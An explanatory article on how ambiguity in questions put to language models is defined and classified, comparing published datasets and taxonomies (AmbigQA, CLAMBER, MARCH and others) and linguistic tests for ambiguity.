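# How to classify ambiguity in questions put to language models

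## What makes a question ambiguous

A question is ambiguous when people can understand it in more than one way and the difference affects the answer. For example, the answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi if the person asking means the country and Atlanta if they mean the US state, and the wording doesn't indicate which.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receive many questions of this kind, often without the shared surroundings that help two people in a room understand each other. A model can answer such a question outright, ask the user what they meant, or cover several possibilities in one reply. To choose well, it has to recognize that the question is ambiguous and, preferably, in what way. Researchers who build and test these models therefore collect questions and have people or other models label them.

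Most of this work is on open-domain question answering, where a system answers any factual question from a large body of text, such as Wikipedia, without being told which page to use. The system usually starts with retrieval, which means searching the text for relevant passages, and then draws its answer from them.

### Readings and answers

A reading is one way of understanding a question. Researchers usually specify a reading by writing a clarified question, which is a rewrite that leaves only that reading. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, built a large dataset this way from 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. They paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When a worker found more than one, the worker wrote a version of the question for each answer, editing the original as lightly as possible until only that answer fitted.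 For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two answers on Wikipedia, a London premiere on 4 November 2001 and a general release on 16 November, so it splits into one question about the premiere and one about the general release.

More than half of the questions in the development and test portions of the dataset had several answers. In many cases, workers could find the ambiguity only by reading the pages. The count also depended on how thoroughly workers searched. In the training portion, where Min and colleagues used one worker per question, the share was 47%. They attributed the lower share to readings that the worker missed.

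The AmbigQA workers identified a question's readings through its answers, but readings and answers do not always correspond one to one. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, separate clarified questions, readings and answers. Two clarified questions can express the same reading in different words. Two readings can also share an answer. "What is the tallest building in the world?" might refer to height at the highest occupied floor or at the tip of the spire, and the same building may be tallest by both measures. Nahum and colleagues call this latent ambiguity and think it worth detecting, because a later question in the conversation, such as "How tall is it?", can have a different answer under each reading. Raters can therefore correctly label the tallest-building question clear if they compare only answers, or ambiguous if they compare readings.

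Grammar can also make a question ambiguous. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 2,209 ambiguous questions, gives this example: "What is the model of the telescope the detective saw the suspect with?" Either the detective was looking through the telescope or the suspect was carrying it. Every word keeps its ordinary meaning in both readings, but "with" belongs to a different part of the sentence in each.

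The telescope question is also a multi-hop question, meaning that a system must answer several linked questions in order to answer it (which telescope was it, and what model is that?). Ambiguity in an early step can hide ambiguity in a later one. Park and colleagues use a question about the best-selling pickup from the company that makes the "Mustang". The pickup is a truck if the Mustang is a Ford car, but it is the magnetic part under the strings if the Mustang is a Fender guitar. A system that settles on the car at the first step misses the other sense of "pickup". Park and colleagues classified 2,085 user queries from a public log of chatbot conversations and found that 61.7% were ambiguous and 13.3% were both ambiguous and multi-hop.

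### Broad meanings and unclear borders

"Where is the Colosseum?" also has several answers: Rome, Italy and Europe. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, compare it with the Georgia question to show why counting answers is misleading. Rome, Italy and Europe are all true together and differ only in precision, whereas Tbilisi and Atlanta cannot both be the capital of the same Georgia. Both questions have answer diversity, meaning many different answers, whether or not they conflict. The Georgia question also has answer conflict, meaning two valid answers that cannot appear in one response without one of them becoming false, irrelevant or misleading.

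Lee and colleagues detect such conflicts between answers automatically using natural-language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The Colosseum is in Rome" entails "The Colosseum is in Italy", and "The capital of Georgia is Tbilisi" contradicts "The capital of Georgia is Atlanta" if "Georgia" means the same place in both. Answer conflict is one of several competing tests for ambiguity.

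Linguists and philosophers also distinguish ambiguity from generality, where an expression has one meaning that covers many cases. "I am going to visit my aunt" leaves open whether the aunt is a mother's sister or a father's sister, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) explains that this does not give "aunt" two meanings. The word means the sister of a parent. The question "How many cousins does Anna have?" is general in the same way. "Cousin" covers both sexes, so the right answer counts both, and a system does not need to ask whether the question is about male or female cousins.

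A phrase with one broad meaning is easy to mistake for an ambiguous one, because the meaning often covers cases that people care about telling apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "I ordered filet mignon", which leaves open whether the meat should arrive cooked. A diner who gets it raw will say "that's not what I meant", and a customer at the butcher's won't, but the phrase means the same thing in both places. For someone labelling questions, that objection is therefore rather weak evidence of ambiguity.

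A word is vague when it has what philosophers call borderline cases. In "Which recent films are set in Rome?", a film from last month is recent and a film from 1950 is not, but for many films in between, no fact about English settles whether they are recent. A word can be ambiguous, vague and general at once, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* shows with "child". The word is ambiguous because it can mean someone's offspring of any age or only young offspring. In the second sense it is vague, since no exact day marks the end of childhood, and general, since it covers both boys and girls.

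The same entry suggests that a speaker can settle an ambiguity by reporting which sense they had in mind, because the word already has both senses. They cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" by intending it. So a clarified version of the Georgia question picks one of two existing readings, while a clarified version of the films question adds a cut-off, such as the last two years, that the original never contained. This is why trying to list all the readings of a vague question is hopeless. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, accordingly put requests for the "best" smartwatches, where the standard is open and the possible interpretations may be endless, in a different class from questions about "the Giants", who are either a football team or a baseball team.

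Scholars disagree about whether vagueness is separate from ambiguity. Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and Vagueness*, treats the two as distinct in their essential features. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, since one vague expression is related to many others. Raters don't need to settle this dispute, because they can still ask whether the user has to choose from a short list of meanings or set a boundary for a term.

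### Missing detail

A question can have clear words and grammar but leave out a time, place, person or purpose on which the answer depends. This is called missing detail, or underspecification. For example, "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" doesn't specify a year. The question comes from *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of about 12,000 items, which pairs it with the clarifying question "Which year of the World Cup are you referring to?" But whether a detail is missing can depend on how the question is read. Someone might want Argentina's total over all tournaments, and then no year is missing.

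Zhang and colleagues also give the example "When did he land on the moon?", which they class as semantic ambiguity because the context does not make clear who "he" is. Many philosophers of language would object to that label. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a word like "I" has a single meaning but refers to different people depending on who is speaking, so it is context-sensitive but not ambiguous. The same reasoning seems to apply to "he" here. Question answering researchers mostly ignore this objection, with some justification, since the system cannot answer the question in either case. But the example does show that whether a question is ambiguous depends on what came before it, since this one has a single reading if the user's previous message was about Neil Armstrong.

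The terms "ambiguous" and "underspecified" overlap, and papers define them differently. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for AI agents, calls a request ambiguous if it has several valid interpretations, each leading to a complete answer, and underspecified if it lacks something needed to finish the task. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) treats every ambiguous sentence as underspecified, because outside information would settle its meaning, but an underspecified sentence may have only one reading. Huang and colleagues use "underspecified" broadly, to cover missing information ("what's the capital?"), ambiguous names, unclear perspective and vague standards.

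With that wide definition, their automatic classifier flagged 15.9% of the questions they sampled from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53.4% of those from a harder benchmark called FRAMES. These percentages are rough, because the classifier matched the existing labels only 71% to 77% of the time. They also cannot be compared directly with the figures from AmbigQA or the chatbot logs, because each project counted something different.

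### What the model does not know

"Who was mayor of Tbilisi in 1912?" has one reading. A model may still get it wrong, or give one name today and another tomorrow, because it does not know. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate this uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about the question, and write the way the two combine as a sum:

P(answer | question) = sum over readings of P(answer | reading) × P(reading | question)

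The last term is the model's uncertainty about what the user means, and the term before it is the model's uncertainty about the facts once the meaning is fixed. If a model gives the two Georgias equal weight and can correctly name both capitals, it will answer "Tbilisi" half the time and "Atlanta" half the time. If it interprets the mayor question correctly but gives two names equal probability, its answers will also split evenly, so someone who sees only the answers cannot tell the cases apart. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) raises the same problem for the uncertainty scores that developers use to predict a model's mistakes. Researchers usually call uncertainty from ambiguous input aleatoric and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic.

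One remedy is for the system to write several clarified questions, answer each, and subtract the average spread of answers within each clarified question from the total spread. Entropy is the usual measure of spread, and it is 0 when the answer is always the same and 1 bit when two answers are equally common. For the model that has learned both capitals, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which correctly indicates ambiguity. For the model that gives inconsistent answers about the mayor, it is 1 − 1 = 0, which correctly indicates no ambiguity.

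Nahum and colleagues prove that the method can both miss ambiguity and report it where there is none. A model that has only learned about Atlanta will answer "Atlanta" for either Georgia, so the calculation gives 0 − 0 = 0 even though the question is ambiguous. A model that is sensitive to wording may name one mayor for one phrasing and a different mayor for another phrasing with the same meaning, so the calculation gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit of ambiguity for an unambiguous question.

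Some published labels deliberately count a model's ignorance as a source of ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues have a category for unfamiliar things, with "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast" as the example, and they filled it with questions about invented entities, all labelled ambiguous. This is understandable, because a model that has never heard of a product does better to ask the user about it than to quote the price of something else. Lee and colleagues object that such definitions tie the label to one model's abilities and make it sensitive to future updates. That objection is hard for anyone labelling questions to answer, since releasing a better model does not make the mayor question any clearer.

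Research on questions about pictures draws a similar distinction. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022) calls a question ambiguous when the people answering it are responding to different underlying questions. It treats a picture that lacks the information needed to answer as a separate problem, though a question can have both.

Ignorance should be kept separate from ambiguity because it needs a different response. If a question is ambiguous, the system has reason to ask the user or hold back, whereas a gap in the model's knowledge is a reason to hedge, look the fact up or improve the model. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) recommends that a system ask when the user's intent is unclear and the model knows enough to answer once the user replies. Asking the user what they meant by the mayor question would not help.

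### What a wrong label costs

When a system misses an ambiguity, it commits to one reading and confidently answers what may be the wrong question. Someone who asks about Georgia while planning a trip to the Caucasus reads about Atlanta. That user will notice the mistake, but one who is given a film's premiere date, or the goals from the wrong World Cup, may well not. The opposite error is a false alarm, as when a system mistakes the several correct answers to where the Colosseum is for ambiguity. In the example Lee and colleagues give, it asks "Do you mean the city or the country?", and the user has to deal with a needless question before getting an answer.

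Which error is worse depends on the setting. *Clarify When Necessary* notes that people may want a system to ask often when the stakes are high, so it measures how well a system ranks questions by their need for clarification instead of fixing one cut-off. It also depends on what the system does with the label. The survey *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLM* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025) compares three responses. Silently rewriting the question carries the highest risk, because the user never sees which reading the system chose. A longer answer that covers each reading is less risky, and asking the user to clarify carries no risk but requires their full attention. A false alarm on the Colosseum question would do very little harm if the reply were one sentence naming both the city and the country.

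Missed ambiguity also distorts the tests researchers use to judge models. Huang and colleagues take their title from a benchmark question, "Who is the richest club in the championship?" The official answer is Manchester City. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered Leicester City and was marked wrong, although the question does not say which championship, which year or what counts as rich. When the researchers had another model rewrite such questions from the same benchmark to add the missing details, GPT-4o's score for word overlap with the official answers rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. The rewriting model had seen those answers, so the gain is an upper limit.

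A yes-or-no label would mark these questions as ambiguous without showing how to fix them. The Georgia question needs a choice between two places, the moon question needs a name, and the telescope question needs rewording to show who was holding the telescope.

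## Choosing a set of types

Anyone who wants labels that show how to fix a question first needs a list of types. Researchers have published at least ten such lists since 2020, and the same question may count as semantic on one, contextual on another and syntactic on a third. Much of this disagreement arises because some lists only describe a dataset, while others guide how software responds to users.

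### Lists that describe one dataset

After collecting the AmbigQA questions, Min and colleagues sorted 100 random examples into six types to describe what their workers had found. The most common type was an unclear event, at 39%. For example, Meredith and Derek in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7, so the question of which season they marry in has two answers. In 27% of the examples a property was unclear, such as whether the number of episodes in a season includes a bonus episode. In 23% two people or things shared a name, like the American football players Clay Matthews Jr. and Clay Matthews III. In 16% the kind of answer wanted was unclear, since "who sings" a song could mean the group or its lead singer. The time was unclear in 13%, and 3% were double questions, such as one that asks for both the British prime minister and the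 viceroy during the Quit India movement.

These shares add up to 121% because a question could have several types. With only 100 examples, each share also has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so shared names may really be as common as unclear properties. Double questions are an odd type to include, because a question that asks for two people isn't ambiguous, and one sentence can name both.

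Guo and colleagues made a similar list in 2021 for Abg-CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives examples of the four types in that list. "What is his name?" has an unclear pronoun if the passage mentions a husband and a son. "What was everyone doing?" has an unclear time if the passage describes an accident, because it could refer to the moments before or after. A question about what some pupils were reading has an unclear answer type, since the answer could be "novels" or the title of one book. The last type is an unclear event. In one story, the police identify a suspect by name but CNN doesn't, so whether the suspect "was identified" depends on whether the question is about the police investigation or CNN's coverage of it.

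Both lists include time, events and answer types. The main difference is that Abg-CoQA has pronouns where AmbigQA has shared names. This is because AmbigQA's questions come from Google searches, where people have to name the person they are asking about, while Abg-CoQA's come from conversations about a passage, where people can just say "his".

Zhang and colleagues criticize both lists for relying on a limited set of factual questions and for not defining the categories precisely. The second criticism matters more to someone labelling questions. Min and colleagues illustrate each type with an example, which is enough for a description, but a rater with a new question would have to guess the boundary between "events" and "properties".

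### Lists for language models

Zhang and colleagues wanted CLAMBER to test models on many kinds of ambiguity, so they began with a general framework for evaluating collaborative systems. They asked whether the problem arises when the model takes in the question or when it completes the task. This gave them three dimensions, which they split into eight categories.

Two of the dimensions concern interpreting the question. "Epistemic misalignment" covers clashes with the model's knowledge, and includes the category for unfamiliar things and another for contradictions. In the example of a contradiction, a model must output X if a sentence mentions something from an unnamed category and Y if it doesn't. "The critic is in the restaurant" gets an X and "The butterfly is in the river" gets a Y. The category could be humans or indoor places, so "The boar is in the theatre" could get either Y or X.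 "Linguistic ambiguity" includes lexical ambiguity, as in "Tell me about the source of Nile" (where the river begins, or a board game), and semantic ambiguity, as in "When did he land on the moon?"

The remaining dimension, "aleatoric output", covers well-formed questions that leave out something the answer depends on. Its four categories are "whom" (a request for gift ideas that doesn't describe the recipient), "where" (a question about how to reach New York that doesn't give a starting point), "when" (a question about Argentina's World Cup goals that doesn't say which World Cup) and "what" (any other missing information).

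Of the 5,782 ambiguous questions in CLAMBER, 3,283 (57%) fall under this last dimension. The leftover category, "what", is the largest of the eight, with 1,255 questions. But these counts don't measure how often users write each kind of question, because Zhang and colleagues filled the categories from different existing datasets, using one about pronouns, for instance, for the pronoun questions.

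This way of building the benchmark also blurs its categories. Zhang and colleagues took the AmbigQA questions that had several answers and sorted them by hand into whom, where, when and what. Many AmbigQA questions contain shared names, which should be lexical by CLAMBER's own definitions. One of the published examples of "what" is "Who played Thanos in Guardians of the Galaxy?", where the title could mean a television series, a 2014 film or a game. This ambiguity is hard to distinguish from that of the river and the board game. A rater using only the definitions would probably classify many of these questions differently from the dataset.

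CLAMBER has no categories for syntactic or pragmatic ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues explain in a footnote that these are not common in information retrieval, the study of search. Tanjim, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Detecting Ambiguities to Guide Query Rewrite for Robust Conversations*. They studied about 3,000 queries to Adobe's assistant for business customers and found around 400 ambiguous ones. They classed 63.55% of these as pragmatic, 31.90% as syntactic and 4.55% as lexical, and faulted CLAMBER for overlooking the first two kinds.

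The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they use the words differently. The Adobe researchers call a query syntactic if its structure allows several interpretations or is incomplete. Their example is "Business event", a fragment that can be parsed only one way but doesn't say what the user wants to know about business events. So the 31.90% does not show that questions like the one about the detective's telescope are common. Their example of pragmatic ambiguity is "How many do I have?", sent after the user had asked what a segment is (a term in Adobe's software). CLAMBER does cover questions that lack context, which it calls "semantic", but it has no category for fragments.

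Adobe's types make more sense given their purpose. The designers wanted to avoid asking users clarifying questions, so their assistant rewrites unclear queries by itself. The types correspond to ways of detecting those queries. A small trained model detects the pragmatic and syntactic ones, and simple rules detect the lexical ones, which mostly contain an identifier such as "abc123" with no indication of whether it belongs to a dataset or a segment. The assistant has to determine what kind of thing "abc123" is, even though a linguist would hardly call it a word with several meanings.

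### Where "general ambiguity" came from

The idea of "general ambiguity" came from studies of search logs, which found that people often make a query narrower or broader when they revise it. Tang, Soulier and Guigue (2025), in *Clarifying Ambiguities*, noticed that research on clarifying questions had mostly dealt with narrowing. They proposed a list in which each type is also an instruction to the model. "Semantic" means that the model should work out which meaning the user has in mind. "Specify" means that the query is clear but too broad, so the model should help narrow it. "Generalize" means that the query is narrower than what the user wants, so the model should suggest something broader.

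Their example is the query "mirror effect in small room". The user may want something more specific, such as where to put a mirror to make the room brighter. Or they may want general advice on decorating small rooms, and mentioned mirrors because that was the one trick they knew. A model that only offers narrower options will miss the second possibility.

Park and colleagues adapted this list in September 2025 for MIRAGE, a benchmark of 1,142 multi-hop questions, which they later revised and expanded into MARCH. MIRAGE has three types, syntactic, general and semantic, for which Park and colleagues cite two sources. The paper by Tang and colleagues lists "general" as "generalize", and the survey of conversational question answering by Tanjim and colleagues supplies "syntactic". This survey is easy to confuse with the Adobe study, which has the same first author and year. The difference matters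 because the survey calls a sentence syntactically ambiguous only when people can parse it in different ways. Fragments like "Business event" therefore do not belong under "syntactic" in MIRAGE.

In MARCH, Park and colleagues renamed "general" to "constraint" but kept the definition, so labels from the two versions are equivalent for this type. The new name is better because "general ambiguity" sounds as if it applies to questions that are too general, when it applies to ones that are too narrow. It is also easy to confuse with what linguists call generality. "Constraint" names the part of the question that causes the problem, such as an exact date or a version number. The old name still appears in places, including the caption of one of MARCH's prompts.

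The type is odd under either name, because a question can belong to it and still have only one reading. "What was the population of Tbilisi on 4 May 1998?" is clear, but the user would very likely be content with a figure for 1998, and a system that searches only for the exact day may find nothing. The type describes a mismatch between the question and the user's need, while syntactic and semantic ambiguity are features of the language. Anyone who defines ambiguity strictly as having several readings should record general ambiguity separately.

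When Park and colleagues combined the two sources, they kept "generalize" but dropped "specify", even though Tang and colleagues say that most of the types on earlier lists fall under "specify". As a result, it isn't clear how to classify a question that lacks a detail, like the one about Argentina's goals. The table that defines the types limits semantic ambiguity to words and names with several meanings, but the prompt that Park and colleagues gave to models for detecting it also mentions a "vague time". The question about Argentina's goals would therefore count as semantic under the prompt but fit none of the types in the table.

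The omission probably did little harm in MARCH itself. Its questions come from MuSiQue, a dataset that links simple questions into long ones. A typical one might ask for the capital of the country that contains Europe's highest mountain. Such questions are more likely to have too many conditions than too few. Four models unanimously labelled 11,703 of 24,834 MuSiQue questions as over-specific, more than they labelled as semantic (9,544) or syntactic (8,642). People typing into a chatbot, however, tend to say too little, so anyone who borrows these three types for chatbot questions should add missing detail as a fourth.

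### The same questions under seven lists

In their survey, Tanjim and colleagues tried to end the confusion by reducing the earlier lists to three types. Syntactic ambiguity arises when a question can be parsed in more than one way. Semantic ambiguity arises when the grammar is fine but a word, a phrase or the whole sentence is unclear. Contextual ambiguity arises when context is missing, or when a question has several answers without more context. They maintain that every earlier list fits into these three types.

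In 2026, Lee and colleagues abandoned linguistic types and defined four classes by whether valid answers conflict. A question is "surface-detectable ambiguous" if the wording alone shows that something is wrong, as with the fragment "what is the". It is "knowledge-dependent ambiguous" if the wording is fine but someone who knows the facts can see that the answers conflict, as with a question about the capital of Georgia. Unambiguous questions are either "closed", with a single answer or a limited set of answers, or "open", with any number of compatible answers, as with "How should I organize my desk?"

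The table labels five questions using seven of these lists. Some labels come from published statements about the question or its category. Labels marked with an asterisk are inferred only from a list's definitions or examples and are open to argument.

| List | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | "When did he land on the moon?" | "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" | "Real name of gwen stacy in amazing spiderman?" | "What is the model of the telescope the detective saw the suspect with?" |
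|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | entity references* | entity references* | time-dependency* | answer types or properties* | none* |
| Zhang and colleagues | lexical | semantic | when | what | none |
| Tanjim and colleagues, Adobe study | none, or lexical* | pragmatic* | pragmatic* | lexical* | syntactic* |
| Tanjim and colleagues, survey | semantic* | contextual | contextual | contextual or semantic | syntactic |
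| Tang and colleagues | semantic and specify | semantic | specify | semantic or specify* | semantic* |
| Park and colleagues | semantic* | syntactic or semantic | semantic or none* | semantic* | syntactic |
| Lee and colleagues | knowledge-dependent | surface-detectable | knowledge-dependent* | knowledge-dependent* | knowledge-dependent* |

The lists differ least on Georgia. Most include a type for a name shared by two things, though its label varies. The "none" for the Adobe study comes from a comparison by Lee and colleagues, who argue that the study's types don't cover general knowledge. This is rather harsh, because the study's definition of lexical ambiguity includes any term with several interpretations.

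The question about the moon gets the widest range of labels. CLAMBER classifies it as semantic, but the survey moves that whole CLAMBER category to contextual, even though it elsewhere gives unclear reference as an example of semantic ambiguity. Park and colleagues are also inconsistent. Their table of types lists pronouns as a sign of syntactic ambiguity, but their prompt for detecting semantic ambiguity lists an "unclear pronoun". Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by grouping unresolved pronouns with the fragments, since the wording of both is enough to show that the system needs more information.

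The survey uses the Gwen Stacy question to show how much the lists differ. Its literal meaning is a request for the real name of a character in a superhero film, but the user more likely wants the name of the actress. According to the survey, *Clarify When Necessary* therefore puts it under "literal vs. implied interpretation". CLAMBER puts it under "what", the type for a missing detail. A difference in wording may partly explain this. CLAMBER's table of examples prints the question without "amazing", which leaves open which Spider-Man film the user means, and different actresses have played Gwen Stacy in different films.

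The survey's three types don't settle whether the Gwen Stacy question is contextual or semantic. The survey counts CLAMBER's missing-detail categories as contextual and "literal vs. implied interpretation" as semantic, so the label still depends on which earlier paper a rater starts from. The three types cover everything partly because they are so broad that two questions with the same label may have very little in common. "Semantic" includes shared names, unfamiliar products, contradictory instructions and figurative remarks such as "The cake was so dry, it was like eating sand." "Contextual" includes missing details and pronouns, but also cases where a retrieved document contradicts what the model learned in training.

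Matching type names is therefore a bad way to merge two datasets. "Semantic" mostly refers to pronouns in CLAMBER but to shared names in MARCH, so a model trained on both would be trained on contradictory labels. Combining them requires going back to the questions, or at least reading a sample from each category and mapping each one separately.

### Cause, missing element or next action

The lists sort questions in three main ways. The survey and most of MARCH sort by linguistic cause. CLAMBER's largest dimension sorts by the missing element, and Tang and colleagues sort by what the system should do next.

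Sorting by cause shows which part of the question to change. In the Georgia question it is the name, and in the telescope question it is the position of the "with" phrase. This helps people who write or edit questions, and the labels don't depend on any particular product. But raters need some knowledge of grammar, and the cause often makes no difference to the response. For example, a system can handle both questions by asking the user which of two readings they meant.

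Sorting by missing element is easier for raters, and the label largely determines the clarifying question. If the label is "when", the system asks which year. This works less well when nothing in particular is missing. The telescope question isn't missing any words, so a rater would have to force it into "what". The same happens with any ambiguity that isn't about a person, place or time, which is presumably why "what" became CLAMBER's largest category.

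Sorting by action seems the most practical because each label specifies what the system should do, but the right action depends on the product as well as the question. Adobe's assistant keeps the earlier messages and avoids asking questions, so it should silently rewrite "How many do I have?" In a search box with no history, the system can only sensibly ask "How many of what?" If the labels record actions, a team has to relabel its data whenever the product changes.

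Some researchers have tried to connect the approaches by stating which actions suit which causes. In a table in their survey, Tanjim and colleagues mark query rewriting as suitable for all three types, but clarifying questions and long answers as unsuitable for syntactic ambiguity. That restriction is hard to believe, because a system can easily ask, "Was the detective looking through the telescope, or did the suspect have it?" MARCH also contains 739 syntactically ambiguous questions, each with a long answer that covers both readings.

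A sensible compromise is to record the cause along with the clarified questions, and to leave the action to a separate rule that the developers can change. The clarified questions are the most useful part of this record, because nobody can reconstruct them from a label alone. If a rater has written "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" and "What is the capital of the US state of Georgia?", another person can work out the cause, the missing element and the possible actions without having to trust the label.

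### One label, several or none

A set of types is exclusive if no question fits more than one of them. Lee and colleagues criticize earlier lists for having types that overlap, which leaves raters with no principled way to choose. In their comparison, "How should I organize my desk?" gets both "what" and "whom" under CLAMBER, and the Georgia query gets both "semantic" and "specify" under the list by Tang and colleagues. Tang and colleagues set out to make their types exclusive, but their own mirror query also gets two, "generalize" and "specify".

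The types in MARCH are exclusive in the question-answering prompt but not in the dataset. When Park and colleagues built the dataset, they had models check each question separately for each type. The models assigned 29,889 labels to 24,834 questions, so many questions must have received more than one. But the prompt for their question-answering system requires a single type or "none", so a system that follows it can get one type right and still miss another that the question also has.

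Some questions are ambiguous in two ways. "What was the population of Georgia?" contains a name with two meanings and also lacks a year. If raters may choose only one type, they have to leave out the other, and a system trained on their labels may ask about the place but not the year. Allowing several labels, as Min and colleagues did, keeps this information but makes agreement between raters harder to measure. A project that needs single labels can have raters choose the ambiguity that must be settled first. For the Georgia question, that is the place, because the system can't look up a population for any year without first identifying which Georgia the user means.

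The classes that Lee and colleagues propose are mutually exclusive, but four of the five questions in the table end up as knowledge-dependent, so the label does not distinguish a shared name from a missing year or an unclear parse. A few broad classes are easier to keep apart. They suit a system that only has to decide whether to ask a clarifying question, but are less useful to someone who wants to know what to ask.

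The other requirement is coverage, which means that every question gets a label. Lee and colleagues show that neither CLAMBER nor the list by Tang and colleagues has a type for "what is the". They also count it as a gap that none of the three earlier lists in their comparison has a label for "Where is the Colosseum?" This is less convincing, because those lists are for classifying ambiguous questions and this question isn't ambiguous. A project can close that gap by adding the label "not ambiguous".

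Lee and colleagues also narrowed their coverage by removing questions whose answers change over time, such as "When will the next Olympics be held?", and questions that depend on the user, such as "What's my IP address?" Of the 2,000 questions they sampled from AmbigQA's data, they dropped 321 (16%) because the answers change over time. They also dropped questions with several readings that all share the same answer. These exclusions keep a benchmark stable, but a working assistant has to respond to such questions, and its developers need to decide how to label them.

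How much coverage matters also depends on where the questions come from. Roughly 4% of queries to Adobe's assistant fell under its "syntactic" type, which includes fragments. Lee and colleagues looked for fragments, meaningless strings and unresolved pronouns in a log of 10.4 million web searches. Using simple text patterns, they found about 124,000 candidates, then checked 6,336 by hand and confirmed 1,511. At that rate, about 30,000 of the candidates would be true cases, or 0.3% of the log. Someone labelling web searches could put these under "other" without losing much, but someone working on a business assistant should give fragments their own type.

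An "other" label is useful with any set of types, provided that someone monitors it. If many questions end up there, as they did under "what" in CLAMBER, the set probably lacks a type. For factual questions from the public, a reasonable starting set would be syntactic ambiguity, semantic ambiguity and missing detail, with general ambiguity as a separate mark that raters can add to any question, even a clear one. The instructions should also state how to classify ambiguous pronouns. Semantic is the simplest choice, because replacing "he" with a name resolves the ambiguity in the moon question without changing its grammar.

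## Deciding whether a question is ambiguous

Before choosing among these types, a rater has to decide whether the question is ambiguous. Linguists had tests for ambiguous sentences by the 1970s, and question answering researchers have since added a rewriting test and an answer-conflict test. These tests give different results for many ordinary questions. In one set of 1,679 questions, the answer-conflict test classified almost a third fewer questions as ambiguous than the rewriting test did.

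### Tests from linguistics

One test is whether a person could truthfully both affirm and deny the same sentence about the same situation. Suppose Anna lives beside a river, many miles from any financial company. "Anna lives near a bank" is true if "bank" means the side of a river and false if it means a financial company, so the sentence is ambiguous. Now suppose Anna's only cousin is a woman. "Anna has a cousin" is true, and "cousin" is general rather than ambiguous, because nobody could truthfully deny the sentence by claiming they took the word to mean a male cousin.

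Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, explains why this works. An ambiguous sentence can express several claims, and one may be true while another is false. For words like "bank", Huang follows the linguists Gillon and Kennedy in treating the two meanings as belonging to separate words that happen to sound the same. The person who affirms the sentence and the person who denies it are therefore not contradicting each other.

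Questions are neither true nor false, so a rater has to apply the test to an answer. Someone can truthfully affirm "The capital of Georgia is Tbilisi" while thinking of the country, and truthfully deny it while thinking of the US state. But nobody can truthfully deny "The Colosseum is in Italy". That answer only leaves out the city, and ordinary sentences often leave out details. Norvig's *Dimensions of Ambiguity* does not count "I'll do it tomorrow" as ambiguous, even though the sentence leaves open whether the speaker means the morning or the afternoon.

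With a yes-or-no question, a rater can ask whether "yes" and "no" could both be truthful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Smith v. United States, a court case about a law that set penalties for using a firearm while committing a crime. Smith had offered a gun in exchange for drugs. "Did Smith use a firearm?" seems to allow both "yes", because he tried to trade it, and "no", because he never fired it or threatened anyone with it. The question is therefore ambiguous by the affirm-and-deny test. But one could argue that "use" has a single broad meaning, and that people who answer "no" are only thinking of what guns are normally for. The US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in 1993 that Smith had used the gun.

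A bigger difficulty for raters is that an answer can be true in one sense and false in another for reasons other than ambiguity. "Argentina scored 15 goals in the World Cup" is true of the 2022 tournament and false of the 2018 one because the year is missing, not because any word has two meanings. "This coffee is expensive" is true by one person's standard and false by another's. A rater who only wants to know whether the answer depends on something the user left out can accept all these cases, but one who has to separate ambiguity from vagueness and missing detail needs more than this test.

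Specialists disagree about what a positive result shows. Huang retells a story by the philosopher Travis about a woman who paints the red leaves of her Japanese maple green. "The leaves are green" is true when she says it to a regular visitor, but false when she says it to a botanist who needs green leaves for research. Kennedy thinks "green" has two meanings here, because only the visual meaning comes in degrees. The philosopher Belleri replies with the example of a white vase under a green light. "The vase is green" is true for a boy who wants something green to look at and false for a girl who wants something green to take to a St Patrick's Day party, although "green" refers to visible colour both times. For someone labelling the question "Are the leaves green?", this dispute affects only the type they assign, because on either account the right answer depends on what the user wants to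 know.

In *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (1975), the linguists Zwicky and Sadock pay special attention to tests in which one word or phrase has to keep the same sense in two parts of a sentence. "Georgia borders Turkey and Florida" sounds like a joke because "Georgia" would have to be the country for Turkey and the state for Florida. The same restriction applies to grammatical structure. "The detective saw the suspect with a telescope, and so did the sergeant" can mean that both officers looked through telescopes or that both saw a suspect carrying one, but it can't mean one of each. By contrast, "Tom has an aunt, and so does Mary" is fine even if Tom's aunt is his mother's sister and Mary's is her father's.

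To apply this conjunction test to a question, a rater can join two candidate answers in one sentence. "The capital of Georgia is Tbilisi and Atlanta" is jarring, while "The Colosseum is in Rome and in Italy" is merely repetitive.

The conjunction test produces errors in both directions. Zwicky and Sadock warn that tests of this kind sometimes indicate ambiguity in a sentence that, by common sense, is only being used in a special way. Sarcasm is a plausible example, since "Einstein was a genius, and so is whoever parked this car" sounds odd even though "genius" has only one meaning. Similarly, Huang describes the question "Can you pick me up later?" as ambiguous between a request and a question about ability. Raters can usually ignore such cases, because someone who types "Can you tell me the capital of France?" is not asking what the chatbot can do.

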